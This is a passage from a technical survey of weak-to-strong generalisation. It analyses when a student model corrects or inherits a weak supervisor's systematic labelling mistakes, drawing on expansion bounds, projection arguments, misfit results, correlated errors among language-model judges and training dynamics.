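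Cai and colleagues state a similar requirement explicitly. In their setting, a supervisor labels one dataset and the student is tested on another that contains different examples of the same subpopulations. In every subpopulation of the labelled data, the supervisor must give the right answer more often than any particular wrong answer, by a margin of at least γ. The student must be highly robust and, subject to that, agree with the labels as much as possible. The bound on the student's error is then proportional to μ/γ, where μ is an upper limit on the share of inputs that lie very close to an input with a different true answer.

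The supervisor's overall accuracy doesn't appear in this bound. Suppose there are two possible answers and the supervisor is right 55% of the time in every subpopulation, so γ is 0.1. If μ is 1 in 10,000, both datasets have the same mix of subpopulations, and expansion is reasonably strong (a factor of 2 or more on their definition), the student's error is at most 2.4%. A supervisor that is right 95% of the time, but wrong throughout a subpopulation that makes up the other 5%, doesn't meet the condition. By this measure, being slightly better than chance in every subpopulation matters much more than being very accurate on average.

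With more than two possible labels, a network can learn the right one even when it isn't in the majority. Drory and colleagues trained image classifiers on data in which the wrong labels were spread at random. When each class had only one possible wrong label, the networks held up until nearly 50% of labels were corrupted, and beyond that they learned the wrong labels instead. When corrupted labels were drawn evenly from all classes, accuracy didn't drop noticeably until corruption approached 90%. With ten classes and 80% corruption, the right label still makes up about 28% of a typical neighbourhood and each wrong label about 8%. A systematic mistake is more like the case with one wrong label per class, since a supervisor that mistakes poodles for cats gives them all the same wrong label.

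### What a failed condition can tell us

The expansion theorem gives an upper bound on the student's error when certain conditions hold. Clustered errors make those conditions fail, or reduce c until the bound is no better than the sum of the disagreement rate and the supervisor's error rate. The theorem is still true, but this doesn't imply that the student will be wrong, because the theorem doesn't apply to students that don't meet its conditions.

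In the second example, the student corrects all of the same 200 wrong labels, including the isolated ones, so its error is zero in every case. But it disagrees with 20% of the labels, and the theorem gives no way to distinguish whether the extra disagreements are corrections or new mistakes. The theorem's bound on the error is therefore 12% when a quarter of the wrong labels are isolated, 23% when half are, and 40% when all are.

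Such a student is possible even though copying the isolated errors would fit the labels better, because a student can only copy mistakes it can represent. In the grid with the 20 by 20 block, suppose the student's answer can depend only on a point's row. Each of the 20 rows that cross the block contains 20 wrong labels and 80 correct ones. To copy the mistakes in a row, the student would have to give wrong answers at the 80 correctly labelled points, so it gives the right answer throughout and corrects all 400 errors. The value of c is still at most 0.36, and the theorem still can't guarantee an error rate below 5.2%. The correction happens because the student can't vary its answer within a row, and it does not depend on the neighbourhoods.

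Some other theories of weak-to-strong generalisation do not rely on neighbourhood expansion. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses three alternative mechanisms in simple models. In the first, the supervisor has fitted its own training data too closely, and a student with stronger regularisation (a penalty that favours simpler solutions) compensates. In the second, the student's regularisation happens to suit the true pattern better than the supervisor's does. In the third, the student learns the easy features of a task from the supervisor and already has the harder ones from pretraining. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also lists early stopping and greater student capacity among existing explanations. To isolate the effect of the number of weakly labelled examples, it studies a student with none of these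 advantages, which fits the same kind of linear model as its supervisor and trains to convergence.

Each of these mechanisms has its own conditions, and a cluster of mistakes could also defeat some of them. For example, a student with rich pretrained features can better represent the boundary of a cluster, so it could also learn the mistakes inside it. Low expansion therefore removes one reason to expect correction, and the others have to be checked separately.

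On the film reviews, the student made no net improvement on the class that lost the guarantee. For that class, the positive reviews, Lang and colleagues estimated c at 0.50, and the bound of 37% was above the keyword rule's error rate. For negative reviews, where the student corrected most of the rule's mistakes, they estimated c at 0.85, and the bound of 5% was below the rule's error rate. This is what we would expect if expansion were the main source of correction in this task. But the comparison covers only two classes in one dataset, and the estimates of c come from a heuristic search that may have missed the worst sets. The positive labels were also three times as likely to be wrong as the negative ones, which could have hurt the student by itself.

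## When does a systematic mistake form a cluster for the student?

The keyword rule for film reviews makes the same mistakes no matter which student learns from it, but whether those mistakes form a cluster depends on how the student represents the reviews.

A student can copy the rule exactly from word counts, but SentenceBERT embeddings should mix the mislabelled reviews with correctly labelled ones. Lang and colleagues found that a linear classifier on SentenceBERT didn't reproduce the rule. In the worst of five runs, it disagreed with 12% of the weak labels on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones.

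If we assume that the worst disagreement and the worst error rate came from the same run, we can use the identity E = D + α(1 − 2B) to estimate how much of this disagreement came from the student correcting the rule's mistakes. On negative reviews, the student corrected about 86% of the rule's mistakes and overturned about 3% of its correct labels. On positive reviews, it corrected about 41% of the mistakes but overturned about 23% of the correct labels, which cancelled the benefit.

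### What a linear student inherits

If the student is linear, we can calculate exactly which part of a mistake the student keeps. Let f be the true answer as a function of the input, g the weak label and e = g − f the supervisor's error. For any function h, let ‖h‖² be the average of h² over all inputs, so that ‖e‖² is the supervisor's mean squared error. Two functions are perpendicular if the average of their product is zero.

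A linear student can represent any weighted sum of its features. If it minimises squared error on many weak labels, it learns the representable function closest to g, called the *projection* of g and written Pg. The remainder, Qg = g − Pg, is perpendicular to every function the student can represent.

1. The projection of a sum is the sum of the projections, so the student learns Pg = Pf + Pe.

2. Its distance from the truth is Pf + Pe − f = Pe − Qf.

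3. The student can express Pe, and Qf is perpendicular to everything it can express, so their squares add:

student's error = ‖Qf‖² + ‖Pe‖²

The term ‖Qf‖² is the floor, the error the student would have if it trained on true labels. The term ‖Pe‖² is the *transmitted error*, the part of the supervisor's mistake the student can express. The supervisor's error is ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖², so the student improves on it by ‖Qe‖² − ‖Qf‖². The student filters out ‖Qe‖² but adds ‖Qf‖² because it can't fully express the true labels.

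We can apply this to a simplified version of the film reviews. Let the true label m be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and let the weak label k be +1 if the review contains "incredible" and −1 if it contains "horrible". Suppose the two classes are equally common and the weak label is wrong on 20% of each. The average of k × m is then 0.6, and the supervisor's squared error is 0.8.

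| What the student's features express | Floor | Transmitted error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keyword k only | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| The meaning m only | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The student that sees only the meaning predicts 0.6 for every positive review and −0.6 for every negative one. The sign is correct for every review, and the squared error of 0.16 arises only because the predictions are ±0.6 instead of ±1. The student that sees both features copies the rule, because the keyword alone fits the weak labels perfectly.

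Li and Cai give the general version of this formula. In their example, the supervisors' average error is 5, made up of perpendicular components of size 4 and 1, and the student's floor is 2. The student can express only one of the components. Its error is 2 + 1 = 3 if it can express the smaller one and 2 + 4 = 6, worse than the supervisors' average, if it can express the larger one. They also prove that the size of a supervisor's error and the student's floor don't determine whether the student will improve on the supervisor, unless the floor is zero or at least as large as the supervisor's error.

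The formula is exact only for squared error and for a student that learns a true projection. Many training methods shrink the student's predictions towards zero, and a supervisor's mistake can cancel that shrinkage. In an example from Li and Cai, the right answer is 1 and the student's prediction is half the supervisor's label. A correct label therefore leads to a prediction of 0.5, while a label of 2 leads to the right answer. Their results also assume that the representation stays fixed during training, or that fine-tuning behaves approximately as if it did. All their experiments use synthetic data.

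### Disagreement as a measure of correction

If the student can express the truth, ‖Qf‖² is zero and the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by exactly ‖Qe‖². This is also the *misfit*, the mean squared difference between the student's answers and the weak labels. In the table, the student with only the meaning has a misfit of 0.64, and its error is 0.64 lower than the supervisor's.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proved a broader version of this result. The functions available to the student need only form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also available. If the truth is in the set and the student finds the function closest to the weak labels, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit. The proof works because the lines from the student's function to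 the supervisor's and to the truth meet at an angle of 90 degrees or more. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the improvement closely matched the misfit.

The result is much less informative when the student may be unable to express part of the truth. Li and Cai construct two situations that look identical without true labels. In both, the supervisor's answer includes a component that varies between +1 and −1 across inputs, which the student leaves out because it can't express it. If the truth contains the same component, the student's squared error is 1 higher than the supervisor's. If the truth contains the opposite component, this component contributes 4 to the supervisor's squared error and 1 to the student's, so the student improves by 3. The misfit between student and supervisor is 1 in both cases. When the student can't quite express the truth, Charikar and colleagues add a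 term to their bound that grows with the square root of the student's floor, so even a small floor can weaken the guarantee noticeably.

The original theorem doesn't cover cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, which penalises confident wrong answers heavily. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. Where the student's functions don't form a convex set, the paper considers mixtures of several strong models instead, with an extra error term that shrinks as the number of models grows. Neither version lets us measure correction by simply counting changed answers, as the positive film reviews show.

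### Mistakes in directions that both models use

So far the supervisor's errors could be of any kind. If the supervisor is a model trained on true labels, we can say more about where its errors come from.

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) splits each model's representation into two parts. The principal part contains the components that look much the same in the training sample as in the wider population. The rest consists of many small components that barely carry over from one input to another. The supervisor's mistakes come mainly from the part of the true labels that its principal components can't express. The student inherits the portion of those mistakes that its own principal components can express. Xue and colleagues prove that, up to a small error, this inherited portion determines the gap between the weakly trained student's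 predictions and those of the same student trained on true labels.

In their worked example, the supervisor's one useful feature is 60% truth and 40% unrelated noise by variance. The supervisor's squared error is 0.4, of which 0.16 comes from understating the truth and 0.24 from noise. The student has one feature that tracks the truth exactly and a very large number of small random ones. It copies the understatement and uses the random features to memorise the noise in its training labels, so it fits those labels almost perfectly. But the random features take unrelated values on new inputs, so the memorised noise has almost no effect there, and the student's error is 0.16, compared with the supervisor's 0.4.

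Xue and colleagues use this to criticise expansion proofs, which they say explain correction only through a student's failure to fit the weak labels. The criticism is fair if "fit" refers only to the training examples. But the D in the expansion theorem is disagreement over all the inputs the supervisor would label, and this student disagrees with its supervisor on new inputs. The mean squared difference between them is 0.24, exactly the amount by which the student improves. Anyone who measured misfit only on the training examples would see almost none and could mistake the student for a copy of its supervisor.

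Their theory also suggests comparing supervisors without true labels by measuring how much the student's representation captures of what each supervisor's representation misses. Across eight datasets, this measure correlated strongly with the student's error. One set of experiments fine-tuned all of Qwen-7B, a language model, on labels from 28 smaller models, so the pattern isn't limited to students with fixed representations. However, the measure bounds the worst case over all possible true labels and doesn't locate any particular mistake. It also assumes that the supervisor's errors come from what it was unable to learn, which isn't true of a hand-written keyword rule.

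Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, study a different source of error, noise in the true labels from which the supervisor learned. Suppose the supervisor's relevant features span d_w dimensions and the student's span d_s, with an overlap of d_o dimensions. If the student trains on N weak labels, then

student's variance / supervisor's variance = [d_o + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_o)] / d_w

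where variance is the part of the error due to that noise. Dong and colleagues ran simulations with d_w = 200 and d_s = 100. At those sizes and with 10,000 weak labels, the formula gives a student with 6% of the supervisor's variance if the overlap is 10 dimensions, and 46% if it is 90. With unlimited weak labels, the figures only fall to 5% and 45%.

More labels don't help in the overlap because noise that was random in the supervisor's training has become systematic error by the time it reaches the student. Once the supervisor is trained, its errors are a fixed function of the input, and it repeats them on every similar example.

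Dong and colleagues use car brands to illustrate the benefit of a small overlap. A model can recognise a car's brand by its logo or by the design of its body. If the supervisor relies on the design and the student on the logo, the supervisor's mistakes about design resemble random noise for the student, which can average them out. The averaging would fail if the supervisor mislabelled nearly every car of one brand, because the logo would then predict the mistake.

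The variance formula doesn't cover mistakes that the supervisor would make even with perfect training data. For those mistakes, the theorem only limits how much worse the student can be. When Dong and colleagues reduced the noise in their simulations until it no longer dominated the error, the student sometimes failed to improve on its supervisor.

### When do neighbourhoods and features give the same answer?

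A set of mistakes is coherent in the neighbourhood theory if it has few links to correct labels, and in the linear theory if the student's features can express it. These conditions often coincide, as we can check on the 100 by 100 grid from the previous section.

Any pattern of labels on the grid is a sum of 10,000 waves, from a constant to waves that alternate between adjacent points. Suppose the student's features are the 470 or so waves that change least between neighbours, about 5% of the total. The true answer is constant across the grid, so the student can express it exactly, and its floor is zero whether the mistakes are clustered or scattered. The student can also express about 91% of the squared error from the 20 by 20 block of mistakes, but less than 9% of that from 400 scattered mistakes. It therefore inherits roughly ten times as much error from the block, even though the supervisor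 is equally accurate in both cases.

Real representations may partly resemble this one. *Contrastive pretraining* teaches a model to place variants of the same input close together and different inputs further apart. Lang and colleagues point out that contrastive pretraining and expansion both depend on the spectrum of the neighbourhood graph, which describes the graph's slow and fast patterns of variation. A representation built from the slow patterns would group inputs that have many links between them, and a linear student could easily express any mistake that fills such a group.

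The two theories can still make different predictions. The block was a cluster in the neighbourhood graph, but the student whose answer depended only on a point's row corrected the whole block, because that student's features couldn't distinguish the block from other points.

The reverse happens when a feature is present but very small. Suppose a student represents each review by its meaning m and a keyword feature, 0.01 × k. Replacing "incredible" with "horrible" barely changes the representation, so mislabelled reviews have correctly labelled neighbours everywhere and expansion is strong. But a linear student with no penalty on large weights can multiply the keyword feature by 100 and copy the rule exactly. The expansion theorem doesn't apply to this student because it isn't robust, since its answer flips between close neighbours.

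A penalty on large weights can prevent this. If training adds 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights to the squared error, the student copies the rule's answers when the keyword feature is more than about a tenth the size of the meaning feature. When the keyword feature is smaller than that, the student corrects all of the rule's mistakes. So whether the student copies a mistake depends on how large the feature behind it is, as well as on whether the student has that feature.

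### Does a better representation separate truth from mistake?

A more capable student can still copy the rule, even if its richer representation distinguishes a scathing review from an enthusiastic one whatever words they use. In the table, adding the meaning feature to the keyword student lowers the floor from 0.64 to zero, so the student could be perfect if it trained on true labels. But its error after training on the weak labels stays at 0.80.

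For any student that learns a projection, adding features never raises the floor, but it never lowers the transmitted error either. The net effect depends on whether the new features help to express the truth or the mistake. A strong language model can presumably detect whether a review contains "incredible" at least as reliably as a weak one can, so it should be able to copy the keyword rule.

More encouragingly, Dong and colleagues cite evidence that stronger pretrained models tend to represent a task in fewer dimensions. If a model improves by making the relevant meaning more prominent and everything else less so, a supervisor's mistakes are more likely to fall outside the directions the student uses. In the film review example, this would be like moving from the student with both features to the one with only the meaning.

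But those fewer dimensions are the ones needed to predict the true labels. A student trained on human labels could also learn to predict what the human would say, and Burns and colleagues warned that future models may represent human behaviour in detail. Such a student might represent "this review is negative" separately from "a hurried reader would call this review positive". If the labels come from a hurried reader, the second feature fits them better.

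### Correction without expansion

A student can correct a supervisor's mistake without relying on neighbourhoods if the student's features can't express that mistake. Recent theories describe other routes that work by averaging out the supervisor's random variation or by limiting the student's data.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, extend the misfit results by no longer assuming that the student's functions form a convex set or include the truth. The supervisor depends on chance, such as which examples were in its training data, so different supervisors could have led to the same student. If the student's predictions match the average of those supervisors' predictions, with more weight on the likelier supervisors, its expected error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the expected misfit. In a regression example,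 Xu and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large student approaches this average while its misfit stays positive.

Averaging removes mistakes that vary between possible supervisors, but not mistakes they all make. The keyword rule has no random variation, so the average is the rule itself. A student that matched the average would copy the rule, with no misfit and no improvement. The student may still correct the rule for another reason, but this theorem wouldn't explain why.

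*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows that a shortage of data can be enough to keep a student from fully copying its supervisor. The student fits the same kind of model as the supervisor, so the projection formula would predict a perfect copy with unlimited weak labels. When labels are few, many models fit them exactly, and the student is the one with the smallest weights. This restricts it to as many directions as it has examples, so it can reproduce only part of the supervisor. With too few examples the student misses too much of the truth, and with too many it inherits the supervisor's noise. The student can be more accurate than the supervisor over a single range of example counts or over two separate ones, depending on the noise and on how quickly the variance of the inputs falls off from one direction to the next.

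The same paper also considers a student with more features than its supervisor. Whichever is scarcer, examples or features, then determines how much of the supervisor's error passes to the student. Additional weak labels help if features are scarcer, but if examples are scarcer, adding too many labels eventually removes the advantage.

However, the supervisor's errors in this model come from noisy labels and limited training data and are spread over many directions, while a systematic mistake may involve only one. In the film review example with both features at full size, a student that exactly fits one correctly labelled review and one mislabelled review has to give the keyword a weight of 1 and the meaning a weight of 0. The student can therefore copy the rule completely from two examples, so a shortage of labels would give almost no protection against this mistake.

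## Does adding more supervisors help when their mistakes are shared?

If one keyword rule mislabels a film review, a second rule based on different words may label it correctly. We could collect labels from several supervisors and train the student on the majority label. Voting removes most of the mistakes that supervisors make independently, but not those that most of them share.

### A vote among five labellers

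Suppose there are two possible answers and five labellers, each wrong on 20% of inputs. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them happen to be wrong at once:

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 5.8%

Now suppose all five are wrong on the same tenth of the inputs, and each is wrong independently on 11.1% of the rest. Each labeller's error rate is still 20%, but the majority vote is wrong on about 11% of inputs.

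| | One labeller | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the shared region | 10% of inputs | 10% of inputs |
| Errors elsewhere | 10% of inputs | 1% of inputs |
| Total error rate | 20% | 11% |
| Share of errors in the shared region | 50% | 91% |

With fifteen labellers, the errors elsewhere would almost disappear, but the total would stay at 10%.

The effect on the student depends on where the shared tenth lies in its representation. Suppose those inputs form an isolated group, while the other mistakes are well surrounded by correct labels. The largest possible c is then one minus the isolated share of the errors, so voting lowers it from 0.5 to 0.09. A robust student that corrects all the other mistakes has a 10% error rate whether it learns from one labeller or from the vote, because the vote removes only mistakes the student would have corrected anyway. If the ceiling is 100%,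 PGR still falls from 0.5 to 0.09, because the vote is more accurate than one labeller and leaves the student less room to improve.

A robust student can still correct shared mistakes that are thinly scattered, so only mistakes that are both shared and clustered can survive the vote and the student's training.

### What disagreement between supervisors leaves out

Adding more supervisors doesn't let us find their shared mistakes by comparing labels. If f is the true answer and supervisor j's label is f + e_j, the difference between two supervisors' labels is e₁ − e₂, so any error they have in common cancels. Li and Cai show that disagreement reveals only how each supervisor's error differs from the average error. We could add the same function to every supervisor's error, subtract it from the truth, and leave every label unchanged, so we can't identify the common part even with unlimited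 unlabelled data.

That common part also affects how much weight each supervisor should get. Li and Cai's two situations described earlier each have two supervisors, and they look identical without true labels. The student does best with weights of 5/8 on the first supervisor and 3/8 on the second in one situation, and with the reverse in the other. Equal weights put the student's squared error exactly 0.25 above the best achievable in both situations, and no method can guarantee a smaller gap without true labels.

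Even if we knew every supervisor's errors, we could still weight the supervisors badly if we ignored which errors the student inherits. Suppose supervisors A and B make unrelated errors. A has a squared error of 1, all of which the student can express. B has a squared error of 9.01, but the student can express only 0.01 of it.

| Weights chosen to minimise | Weight on A | Weight on B | Squared error the student inherits |
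|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the combined labels | 90% | 10% | 0.81 |
| Error the student inherits | 1% | 99% | 0.01 |

The first choice leaves the student with about 80 times as much inherited error. Li and Cai prove that this ratio has no upper limit. If no weight is negative, though, the extra error can't exceed the largest error the student would inherit from any single supervisor.

They also work out when another supervisor would help a student that already learns from the best combination of the existing ones. For each input, they multiply the new supervisor's inherited error by the combination's, then average these products over all inputs. The new supervisor helps exactly when this average is smaller than the combination's mean squared inherited error. An identical supervisor adds nothing because the two quantities are equal. With the right weight, a supervisor whose mistakes are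 unrelated to the combination's always helps, however inaccurate it is.

In a simulated group of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular direction and 0.34 when they were structured. Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors behave this way. They also show that a sample of true labels can supply the missing information, and that the number of labels needed grows with the number of supervisors rather than with the size of the student's representation.

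### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compares models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Using one model's answers as the answer key also overstated the accuracy of less accurate models, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever the key contained the same mistake.

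Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For instance, two such models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% of them. If two real models with that accuracy agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. They found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

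Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how shared mistakes affect a majority vote by asking nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the vote would have been right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while less than one such item would be expected if their mistakes were independent. Weighting the models by accuracy, or using a standard method that estimates each one's error rates, closed at most 11% of the gap between the vote's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected with independent mistakes.

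The shared mistakes in Kohli's test were partly systematic. About half of the cases where every model was wrong came from answering "contradiction" too readily, although that was the right answer for only 16.5% of items. But the "right answer" was the majority view of 100 human annotators, who sometimes disagreed a lot, so some of these mistakes may be defensible readings.

Kohli summarises the overlap as a number of *effective votes*. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, then

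effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges at that level of correlation would never raise the total to 2.6. The five labellers with the shared region have a correlation of 0.44, which gives 1.8 effective votes.

Hossain and colleagues found similar or higher correlations among more recent models. On one dataset of paired responses, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average error correlation of 0.56, which made the three together equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Ten judges built from five smaller open models had a correlation of about 0.2 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes.

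Effective votes can also be misleading, because a correlation averaged over all pairs of judges can hide a group that fails together. Hossain and colleagues simulated a blind spot in a subgroup of judges by reversing reference answers so that the responses those judges already favoured became wrong. As they reversed more answers, the majority became less reliable, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

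None of these studies measured whether the shared mistakes were close together in a student's representation. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It tested models on financial analyst exam questions and checked whether their answers stayed consistent when the questions were altered. Of 2,014 errors, 1,213 (60%) were on questions where the model was consistently wrong. If we count the altered versions of a question as its neighbours, a supervisor that makes such an error will tend to mislabel the neighbours too. The models' failures also overlapped more than chance would explain, so combining the models did not reliably expose these failures.

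### Similarity between the supervisor and the student

Similarity between supervisors limits which errors a vote can remove, but it is separate from similarity between a supervisor and its student. Five supervisors could share a mistake that the student wouldn't make on its own, or they could make different mistakes while one of them closely resembles the student.

Goel and colleagues tested this second kind of similarity by training three models with 7–9 billion parameters on labels from four models with 1–3 billion, across 15 language tasks. Before training, they measured how similar each student's answers were to its supervisor's. Students gained more from training on tasks where their answers were less similar to their supervisor's, and the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85. Much of this reflects accuracy, since a student that starts far behind its supervisor is less similar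 to it and has more to gain. After adjusting for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35.

On average, the students started at 75.1% accuracy and reached 82.5% after training on weak labels from supervisors that scored 79.2%. Students trained on true labels reached 86.3%. On test questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on true labels got right, Goel and colleagues found that the weakly trained student was right 71.9% of the time. It was right 42.2% of the time on questions that the supervisor got right but the student trained on true labels got wrong. They conclude that the weakly trained student learned things its supervisor knew and also drew on its own knowledge, although some of the 42.2% may be ordinary variation between training runs.

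This is some evidence for choosing supervisors whose mistakes differ from the student's. But the comparison uses the student's answers before training, which don't show what the student could learn to imitate. Goel and colleagues also caution that their results are correlations. To establish a cause, they would need a way to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

### When do different blind spots help?

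The strongest argument for using several supervisors is that they may make mistakes on different inputs. Suppose five supervisors each mislabel a different fifth of the inputs, and each fifth forms an isolated group in the student's representation. A student trained on any one supervisor would see only wrong labels in one group and could copy them all. But for every input, four of the five supervisors are right, so a majority vote makes no mistakes. Taking each label from a randomly chosen supervisor would also help. About 80% of the labels in every group would then be correct, with the wrong ones scattered among them, so the mislabelled inputs would have correctly labelled neighbours.

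Pooling the supervisors' labels works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one in every region, the same condition that Cai and colleagues placed on a single supervisor. With two possible answers, if three of the five supervisors share a blind spot, the majority vote is wrong throughout it.

With more possible answers, one knowledgeable supervisor can be enough. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analyses experts who are each right in a different region and guess at random elsewhere. With five experts and ten possible answers, the right answer gets about 28% of the labels in each region and each wrong answer gets about 8%. A student that always gives the most common answer is right everywhere. If the four non-experts in a region shared a misconception instead of guessing, their wrong answer would get 80% of the labels and the student would learn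 it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training models on human chess games. Models trained only on games between players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, provided they nearly always chose the move they assigned the highest probability. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which the researchers attribute to less variety in the data.

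In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain that when non-experts share a misconception, a student can still learn the right answer if experts label more often within their own subject than outside it. In the example with one expert and four people who share a misconception, the expert has to supply more than half of the labels in that region, which means labelling more than four times as often as each of the others. Abreu and colleagues simulated experts who each knew 1% or 10% of a set of invented facts and wrote mostly about what they knew. With enough experts, the student learned nearly all the facts. But the simulation seems to have drawn each expert's false beliefs separately, so it is a better test of selective labelling than of shared misconceptions.

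If every supervisor labels every example, there has to be a rule for choosing which label to use. Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, note that voting does badly when only one or a few specialists are right. They first train the student with a general supervisor, then assign each example to the specialist whose label is closest to the student's current answer. On an image benchmark, this improved on a single supervisor by more than 15%. However, if the student has learned a mistake from the general supervisor, this rule will select a specialist that makes the same mistake.

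Another approach is to train supervisors to compensate for each other's mistakes. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained each new weak model with extra weight on what the earlier ones got wrong. Students trained on the combined labels improved by up to 3.2% on familiar kinds of questions and up to 2.4% on harder or unfamiliar ones. The method needs true labels for easy questions, so it can't directly target a blind spot that appears only on hard ones.

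Adding ordinary models can also help. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, used up to five small models to supervise a larger one that judged whether answers to science questions were correct.

| Supervisors | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single supervisor of the five | 84.3% |
| Three, training losses averaged | 83.1% |
| Five, training losses averaged | 85.3% |
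| Five, combined by a Bayesian method | 86.6% |
| True labels (ceiling) | 89.8% |

The student reached 84.1% with the best of the three supervisors alone, so adding the other two made it slightly worse. With five supervisors and the Bayesian method, which estimates how the weak labels are distributed, the student closed about 40% of the gap between the best single-supervisor result and the ceiling.

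The supervisors agreed with each other about 75% of the time, which Cui and colleagues consider low enough to call them complementary. Independent models with the same accuracy, about 71%, would agree only 59% of the time. These figures imply that a typical pair was wrong together on about 16% of questions, twice the rate expected by chance. So several supervisors can help even when their mistakes overlap considerably, although the results don't show which mistakes the student stopped making.

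Supervisors with less similar mistakes may also be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. On the same data, a vote among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3% of the time, with only 1.4 effective votes. The mixed group did better on a second dataset, about the safety of responses, with 71.3% against 68.0%. The leading models were much less accurate there, so the small models' accuracy was closer to theirs and the benefit of different mistakes could outweigh the gap.

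## Do trained students copy their supervisor's mistakes?

In experiments, students repeat some of their supervisor's mistakes and correct others. The share they repeat depends on the task, the training method and how long training lasts, and is harder to measure than it seems.

Burns and colleagues made the first measurements in the weak-to-strong setup, using models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining computation. The tasks were chess puzzles, reward modelling (predicting which chatbot reply people will prefer), and 22 language datasets converted to two-way choices. Besides accuracy, they recorded each student's *agreement* with its supervisor, the share of test questions on which the two gave the same answer.

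After plain fine-tuning, students' agreement with their supervisors was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. This pattern held on all three kinds of task and at every model size. Agreement above the supervisor's accuracy proves that the student repeated some mistakes. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%. Correct answers can account for at most 70 of those 80 points, so the student must repeat a wrong answer on at least 10% of questions, which is a third of the supervisor's mistakes.

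We can also compare agreement with the student's own accuracy. For two-way questions, the identity behind the expansion theorem rearranges to

agreement − student's accuracy = α(1 − 2B)

where α is the supervisor's error rate and B is the share of its mistakes that the student corrects. Agreement is higher than accuracy exactly when the student corrects fewer than half of the mistakes. Burns and colleagues mention agreement below accuracy in a handful of settings, where they had added a term to the training objective that favours confident answers.

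### Accuracy can fall as training continues

The student's accuracy typically rose throughout training when supervisor and student were close in size, but when the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the training data. Because the students had not yet seen any example twice, memorising repeated examples does not explain the fall. Something they learned from the weak labels made their answers to new questions worse.

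Burns and colleagues used the true test answers to find when each student was most accurate, so they could measure how much accuracy it later lost. On language tasks, PGR at that point was about 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training. On reward modelling it was about 5 points higher, which is sizeable because those students usually recovered only a tenth of the gap.

Stopping training at the best point isn't a usable method, because finding that point requires the true answers. Using weak labels to decide when to stop left PGR on language tasks about 10 points below the best possible and captured only about a third of the benefit. The 15-point gain may also be slightly too high, since the best of many noisy measurements is often partly luck.

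Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found a similar rise and fall in a setting simple enough to analyse. Each artificial image contains two patches that indicate its class and one patch of noise. The supervisor can use only the easy kind of patch, while the student can also use the hard kind. The supervisor therefore labels nearly all images with an easy patch correctly and guesses on the rest. In their simulation, 30% of images had only hard patches, and the supervisor's accuracy was 85%. Another 30% had one patch of each kind. The supervisor labelled these correctly because of the easy patch, and the student could learn the hard kind from them.

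With 20,000 weak labels, the student soon classified new images almost perfectly, while still disagreeing with the wrong labels in its training data. With further training, it also fitted the wrong labels, and its accuracy on new images declined. In such runs it often ended up no better than the supervisor, and sometimes worse. Oh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the data, at some point in training the student gives the true answer for every training image, including the mislabelled ones.

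They observed this decline but didn't prove that it must happen. They suggest that once the student is confident about the correctly labelled images, those images change it only slightly, while the mislabelled images still change it a lot and can eventually outweigh the others.

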